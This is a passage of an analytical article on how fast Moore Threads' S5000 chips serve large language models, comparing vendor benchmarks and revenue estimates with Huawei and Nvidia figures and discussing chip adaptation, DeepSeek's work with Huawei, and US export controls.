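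The model in the test was an FP8 version of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, DaoCloud reports. Before each run, the engineers filled the cache until 90% of the prompt tokens were already in it. The model then wrote a single token. For each prompt length, the paper gives the highest throughput with a median TTFT of no more than six seconds. Taking away the cached tokens leaves much smaller numbers:

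| Prompt length | Tokens/s per server, as reported | Newly computed, per server | Newly computed, per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 95,920 | 9,592 | 1,199 |
| 128K | 75,028 | 7,503 | 938 |
| 300K | 58,412 | 5,841 | 730 |
| 400K | 44,206 | 4,421 | 553 |

At 64K, a server processes about one and a half prompts a second, and at 400K about one every nine seconds. Counting cached tokens is reasonable for estimating how many agents a server can support, because an agent's next request repeats most of the previous one, but it is misleading as a measure of computing speed. The S5000's 1,199 new tokens a second at 64K are well below the 4,000 reported for R1, though the two tests are hard to compare because GLM-5.2 is a slightly larger model and each new token has to take account of a much longer text. Throughput falls by only about half between 64K and 400K, probably because GLM-5.2 uses sparse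 attention, in which each token draws on only a selection of earlier tokens.

The median is an odd choice because it allows half of the requests to take longer than six seconds. The white paper itself begins by explaining how good averages can hide long waits for a minority of users.

DaoCloud tested the same model on Nvidia's B300 with 4-bit weights. With 8K prompts and nothing in the cache, four GPUs processed 47,806 tokens a second, or about 12,000 each, roughly ten times the S5000's rate at 64K. In a separate test with 32K prompts and a new way of dividing the work, four GPUs processed about 27,300 tokens a second, or 6,800 each, roughly six times the same S5000 rate. The real gap is probably smaller, since longer prompts slow the B300 as well and the S5000 also had to handle the cached part of each prompt.

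### The revenue estimate

Moore Threads goes on to estimate what a server could earn. It uses Zhipu's prices of 8 yuan per million new input tokens and 2 yuan per million cached ones. With 90% of tokens cached, the average price is

0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 yuan per million tokens.

At 2.6 yuan per million tokens, a server that runs at 95,920 tokens a second for 30 days would bring in about 646,000 yuan. Cached tokens, which the server did not have to compute again, account for 1.8 of the 2.6 yuan, or nearly 70% of the revenue.

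For a realistic mixture of prompt lengths, the white paper gives a lower monthly revenue of 564,000 yuan. It averages the speeds for different lengths, weighted by their share of requests, which is 50% at 64K, 40% at 128K, 9% at 300K and 1% at 400K. But long requests keep a server busy for longer, so they should count for more. Dividing total tokens by total time gives about 72,800 tokens a second instead of 83,671, which reduces the monthly revenue to about 490,000 yuan.

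Neither figure is a profit. Moore Threads acknowledges that it left out depreciation, electricity, premises and maintenance, and that real throughput will be lower than in its calculation. The estimate also credits the prefill server with the full retail price of the input, although customers pay for input to get an answer, which also requires decode servers. The white paper therefore cannot show that the S5000 serves GLM-5.2 more cheaply than other chips.

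### Huawei's figures for the same model

Huawei provides the closest Chinese comparison for R1. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a system that connects 384 Huawei Ascend 910C processors through one very fast network. They report 6,688 tokens a second per processor in prefill with 4K prompts, and 1,943 in decode with a TPOT under 50 ms. At that decode rate, each processor serves up to about 97 users, nearly as many as an S5000, but each user receives tokens twice as fast.

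Huawei's lead comes partly from its larger chip. Zuo and colleagues report throughput of 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOPS in prefill and 1.29 in decode. Based on 0dev's figure of 1,000 TFLOPS, the S5000 achieves a similar 4.0 and 1.0, although Moore Threads allowed twice the time per output token (TPOT).

The designs also differ. Huawei's fast network lets engineers spread the experts over 320 processor dies, one per die, so each die reads few weights at each step. If Moore Threads used 32 decode cards for R1, each had to hold about eight of the 256 experts. Its servers are also separate machines, so data moves more slowly between them than within them. Huawei used INT8 instead of FP8, and its team found accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

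When Zuo and colleagues tightened the limit on time per output token (TPOT) to 15 ms, decode throughput fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second per processor. Moore Threads has not given a comparable figure for the S5000, so it is unclear how well the card would perform when users need fast answers.

### Where Nvidia stands

Nvidia's current systems are much faster. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* contains the test most similar to Moore Threads' decode test, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. In one configuration, 32 B200 GPUs processed 12,516 tokens a second per GPU at a TPOT of 47 ms. This figure is an average over all 32 GPUs and counts both input and output tokens. Half of the tokens were output, and 20 of the GPUs handled decode, so each decode GPU produced about 10,000 tokens a second.

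| Chip | Format | Decode throughput per chip | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads S5000 | FP8 | 1,000 tokens/s | up to 100 ms |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | INT8 | 1,943 tokens/s | under 50 ms |
| Nvidia B200 | FP4 | about 10,000 tokens/s | 47 ms |

The B200 thus produced ten times as many tokens as the S5000 while serving each user at least twice as fast. Much of this difference comes from the hardware, since the B200 has about five times the memory bandwidth and 4-bit weights halve the amount of data to read.

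Comparing the chips in FP8 avoids the difference in formats. With 8K-token prompts and 1K-token answers, SemiAnalysis puts Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, at 8,552 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 57 tokens a second. The older H200 processes 1,302. If Moore Threads' two speeds held for the same lengths and it divided its cards perfectly between the stages, an S5000 would process about 3,000, but each user would receive only 10 tokens a second. The GB300 processes 3,404 even when each user receives 130.

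Notebookcheck judged from the December results that the S5000 was slightly ahead of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. My estimate of 3,000 for the S5000 is higher than the H200's 1,302, but the H200 was serving each user nearly six times as fast. The H200's throughput more than doubled when SemiAnalysis lowered the target from 130 tokens a second per user to 57, and it would presumably rise further at 10.

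Nvidia's figures also keep improving. On DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the GB300 reached 9,507 tokens a second per chip at 71 tokens a second per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs MI300X*. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that a single B200 decode server running GLM-5 in FP8 generated up to 500 tokens a second for one user with TileRT, an engine that combines all the decode steps into one kernel.

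Software changes could also make the S5000 faster. DaoCloud's engineers cut the time per output token on their B300s from almost 40 ms to 17 ms without changing the hardware. Most of the improvement came from fixing a mismatch between disaggregation and multi-token prediction, two techniques that Moore Threads also uses.

### Outside tests and smaller chips

All the S5000 speeds above come from Moore Threads, and there appears to be no published outside test of how fast the card serves language models. SemiAnalysis' benchmark articles cover chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, included the S5000 in a training test of its FlagOS software on six AI chips and three models, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's Thread* (2026), which draws on Moore Threads' own account.

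Outsiders can test the S80 more easily because it is a consumer card and llama.cpp, a popular open-source inference program, has a MUSA version. Foleosoft's *Index of /firmware/musa* explains how to run such programs on the card with Moore Threads' official software container. Even so, language-model speeds on the S80 are hard to find.

Moore Threads has published llama.cpp speeds for its M1000 laptop chip of about 21 tokens a second for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 11 for Qwen3.5-9B. It measured both with one user, a short prompt and 4-bit weights. The larger model is faster because it is a mixture of experts with only about three billion active parameters. Running a 35-billion-parameter model is also an advance on the company's March 2025 guide, which recommended a 7B model and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

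Long prompts remain impractical on the M1000. With 16,384 tokens of input, the 35B model took almost eight and a half minutes to produce its first token, then generated about 10 tokens a second.

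## Who does the work, and what does that show about the pairing?

A chip maker can adapt an open-weight model on its own, without the developer's permission, and doing so mainly shows that it wants customers. Sometimes an outside organisation, such as a company that sells access to models, tunes the serving software with the chip maker. The best evidence that a model will run on a chip is code written for that chip by the model's own developer, because few developers would spend their engineers' time on a chip they did not plan to use.

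Moore Threads did most of the known adaptations for its chips itself:

| Who did the main work | Cases on Moore Threads' chips |
|---|---|
| Moore Threads | distilled R1, GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and H3, most other models of 2026 |
| An outside organisation with Moore Threads | full R1 (SiliconFlow), FlagOS training test (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) |
| A model developer with Moore Threads | JD's JoyAI (planned), possibly Zhipu's GLM (according to a broker) |

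Zhipu's GLM-5 is typical. According to GMT8 Press, Zhipu released the model and Moore Threads did all the adaptation work, using SGLang. It is less clear who did the work for China Mobile's Jiutian. GMT8 Press reports that Moore Threads called it the first large-scale deployment of a central state-owned company's model on Chinese GPUs. That description suggests that China Mobile took part, but the results Moore Threads cited came from tests, and it gave no number of users.

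Day-0 support could mean that a developer cooperated with Moore Threads by sharing the weights or design early. It doesn't prove this, because engineers can finish some adaptations within hours, as with MiniMax's H3. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that engineers can use FlagOS to adapt a new model to 12 different chips within a day.

Adaptation also does little to distinguish a chip maker, because its rivals can use the same weights. Global Times reported that Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company with more than three times Moore Threads' revenue in the first half of 2026, had also adapted GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. More than ten Chinese chip makers supported SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on its launch day (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). A buyer who wants to run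 one of these models can choose among several suppliers, so price, speed and availability probably matter more than adaptation.

### What DeepSeek does for Huawei

Moore Threads adapted DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library, to its own chips to run Kimi K3, but DeepSeek itself published a version for Huawei's Ascend chips.

That version was part of a larger release on 30 September 2026, which also added Ascend support for the kernel language TileLang and for DeepSeek's matrix multiplication and attention libraries. DeepSeek and Huawei announced a partnership on chip software at about the same time (Rao, 2026, *Deepseek and Huawei partner to develop AI software*). DeepSeek said that Huawei's team had supported the work without reservation (东方财富网, 2026, *与华为共生的模型创业公司，不只有DeepSeek*). The two companies also developed a system that links 128 Ascend 950 cards.

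Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the relationship as a trade. Huawei has chips and basic software but no leading AI laboratory to prove that the chips can train and run top models. DeepSeek has the models and the engineers but cannot buy all the computing power it needs. 东方财富网 reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected DeepSeek to get priority access to new Ascend chips because its models work on them.

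DeepSeek is also helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. Huawei engineers have spent long periods at DeepSeek's offices. Huawei has also sent engineers to Moxin, a Hangzhou start-up that makes models for generating interactive video. Moxin's founder, Chen Tianrun, said such help from a foreign chip maker would usually be expensive or unrealistic.

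On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the inference software behind its own service. DeepSeek had already used it to serve its V4.1-Flash model to large numbers of users on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours of operation, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median time to first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens a second.

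These speeds are far better than those Moore Threads has published. In its R1 test, each user received about 10 tokens a second, and its GLM-5.2 test allowed a median wait of six seconds for the first token. The gap does not show how much the chips differ, because the models were different and most of DeepSeek's input tokens came from the cache. But DeepSeek's figures come from real users, while Moore Threads' come from tests it designed.

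The revenue figures also differ in how they were obtained. Chu reports that DeepSeek calculated that each Ascend card earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. Moore Threads' highest estimate for GLM-5.2, 646,000 yuan a month for an eight-card server, works out at about 112 yuan per card-hour. The two figures are close, and both are revenue, not profit, but DeepSeek's is based on live operation, while Moore Threads' is a calculation that ignores the decode servers.

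DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not abandoned Nvidia. The public version is more limited than DeepSeek's live service. It handles offline inference (processing a prepared batch of requests), so another company would have to build its own system for serving users.

Moore Threads may still benefit from DeepSeek's work, because it has its own TileLang compiler and could reuse some kernels that DeepSeek writes in that language. Its engineers would have to redo any tuning that depends on the Ascend chips' memory and processing units, and much of a kernel's speed comes from that tuning.

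### Has adaptation led to use?

Moore Threads' revenue reached 1.736 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 3.289 billion yuan in the first nine months, as 张 reported in *利好！国产GPU龙头摩尔线程，20000卡全功能GPU产品交付，将主要用于大模型训练* (2026). The company made a small net profit over the nine months but lost 131 million yuan before one-off items.

Cloud products (data-centre cards, complete machines and KUAE clusters) brought in about 97.5% of the first-half revenue. Yang Delong, an economist at First Seafront Fund, told Global Times that rising demand for inference was driving sales of Chinese AI chips in general. That may well be true of Moore Threads, but its revenue alone can't confirm it, because customers can use all of these products for either training or inference.

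On 6 December 2026 Moore Threads announced in a stock-exchange filing that it had delivered 20,000 S5000 cards for a single cluster, its largest delivery to date. The customer, whom 张's report does not name, ordered them through server makers and distributors and will use them mainly to train large models, with inference as a secondary use. All the cards are installed and switched on. Moore Threads warned that further orders were uncertain.

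The S5000's specifications suit that choice. If the card achieves 74% of an H100's training performance, as Moore Threads' comparison implies, the cluster equals about 14,800 H100s for training. It equals only about 9,600 by memory bandwidth, which limits decode.

Moore Threads and JD Cloud, part of the e-commerce group JD, said in September that they would build a larger cluster, with 100,000 GPUs, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). They intend to use it for training and inference, and to offer computing capacity to other companies. They will also work together on JD's JoyAI models, from the chips to model training. This is the clearest case of a named model developer committing to Moore Threads' hardware, though it is still only a plan.

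Government policy may explain some of this demand. Two days before the JD announcement, China's industry ministry called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more cards and for more work to adapt infrastructure to Chinese chips. So a company may buy Chinese chips to follow policy or prepare for a shortage of imports, even if it hasn't found them to be the best way to serve its users.

The most direct evidence of commercial inference comes from Moore Threads' finance chief, Xue Yansong. At a results briefing on 1 December 2026, Xue described "Token factories", which Moore Threads is building with partners to sell model output. The factories split prefill and decode between different kinds of chip. Xue said the scheme already handled real business traffic from a leading model company, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程：公司联合合作伙伴打造AI Token工厂，已承接头部模型厂商实际业务* (2026), but the report doesn't name the company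 or give the amount of traffic.

The model company may be Zhipu. 中财网's *摩尔线程两万卡交付落地 CSP与大模型客户双突破* (2026) summarises a broker's research note that names Zhipu as Moore Threads' partner in the scheme. The note gives a generation speed of over 50 tokens a second and a KV cache hit rate of more than 90%. Zhipu's involvement would fit with Moore Threads' white paper, which used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Zhipu's prices. But a broker's note is weaker evidence than a statement from Zhipu, and brokers often rely on what a company's managers tell them.

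If the report is right, the cache figure supports the white paper's assumption that 90% of prompt tokens are already in the cache. The generation speed is less informative about the S5000. If the Token factory follows the white paper's design, that speed depends on the GPU that handles decode, presumably one of Nvidia's. Zhipu's users would then be getting answers from a Chinese model running on both Chinese and American chips.

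### Training on Chinese chips

Training is harder than inference because the chips must also calculate how to change the weights, and thousands of cards must work together for weeks. Shen (2026) reports in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that in June 2026 Chinese chips were already common in inference, but none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the first and most demanding stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

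Several Chinese companies have since reported training models on Chinese chips. Chi and Xu report that Meituan completed the full training of LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese cards later that month, and that China Telecom trained its 285-billion-parameter Xing4.1-Preview entirely on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. ByteDance said it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

Huawei's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that a chip maker can also do part of the training without the developer. A team from Huawei and three research institutions used at least 1,000 Ascend chips for the model's post-training, a later stage that teaches it to follow instructions. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) does not list DeepSeek among the participants.

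Moore Threads has less to show so far. In December 2025 it reported that its 10,000-card cluster used 60% of its theoretical computing capacity when training ordinary models and 40% when training mixture-of-experts models, according to Huanqiu. Most of the models it adapts are mixtures of experts, so the lower figure is more relevant. In July 2026 the company demonstrated training a 236-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on more than 25 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026).

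### Do open weights weaken export controls?

Some analysts believe that Chinese models are helping Chinese chips overcome US restrictions. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Chinese teams can now build on DeepSeek's tested Ascend software instead of starting from scratch. Liu thinks Nvidia must now ease its restrictions on sales to China or cut its prices, though only the price cut is fully in Nvidia's power because the US government sets the restrictions. Huang Haifeng, a technology commentator, described a loop in which Chinese models bring real users to Chinese chips and the experience improves both.

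Open weights make this loop easier to start. Without them, a young chip company would have to persuade a developer to share a private model before it could test its software on a model that customers wanted. AI Proem's *Part 2* describes DeepSeek-V4 as a "reference workload", a shared test that helps Chinese companies improve their hardware and software together. Using Chinese chips to run models for users can also free imported chips for training.

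Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) adds that export controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that the chip shortage probably encouraged Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. If so, the controls helped create the models that now make Chinese chips useful.

Sceptics reply that running an existing model is the easy part. AI Proem itself warns that V4 does not prove that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training the most advanced models, or that Huawei's software has caught up with CUDA. Adapting a model also does not increase the supply of chips. A country's total computing power depends on how many chips it can make and how fast they are, the two quantities Epoch AI combines to compare Huawei with Nvidia.

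Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in Chinese chip production. This memory sits in stacks next to the processor and supplies data through thousands of short connections, which makes it especially valuable for decode. Shan and Patel also found that Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in many versions because only a fraction of the processor dies and memory stacks meet the full specification.

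Developers still complain of shortages. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the main constraint in building it, according to Chi and Xu. Gary Ng, an economist at Natixis, told Shen that relying on Chinese suppliers may slow the country's AI labs but is also giving China a complete domestic supply chain, which few countries have.

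Supporters of the first view can answer that better software has much the same effect as more chips. AMD's hundredfold gain with DeepSeek-V4 Pro is one example. Yan also said that MiniMax had increased M4's efficiency 55-fold in two months, partly through sparse attention. A country with slow chips and good engineers may therefore have more usable computing power than its chip production suggests.

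This is a good argument for the kind of work DeepSeek does with Huawei, but a weaker one for most of Moore Threads' announcements, which show that a model runs but rarely how efficiently. Nvidia's customers can also get many of the gains, because sparse attention reduces computation on any chip and DeepInfer is free for anyone with Blackwell GPUs. Such improvements can therefore ease China's shortage without closing the gap with the United States.

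The two views are partly about different things, and both could be right if Huawei can supply one favoured laboratory while China as a whole remains short of chips. Patel co-wrote both the 2025 analysis of the memory bottleneck and the 2026 forecast that DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

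Moore Threads plans to split inference between two kinds of chip, with its S5000 handling prefill and another GPU handling decode. This would let a Chinese company serve many more users with each imported chip. But if the decode GPU is Nvidia's, the service still depends on a product that the US government can restrict.
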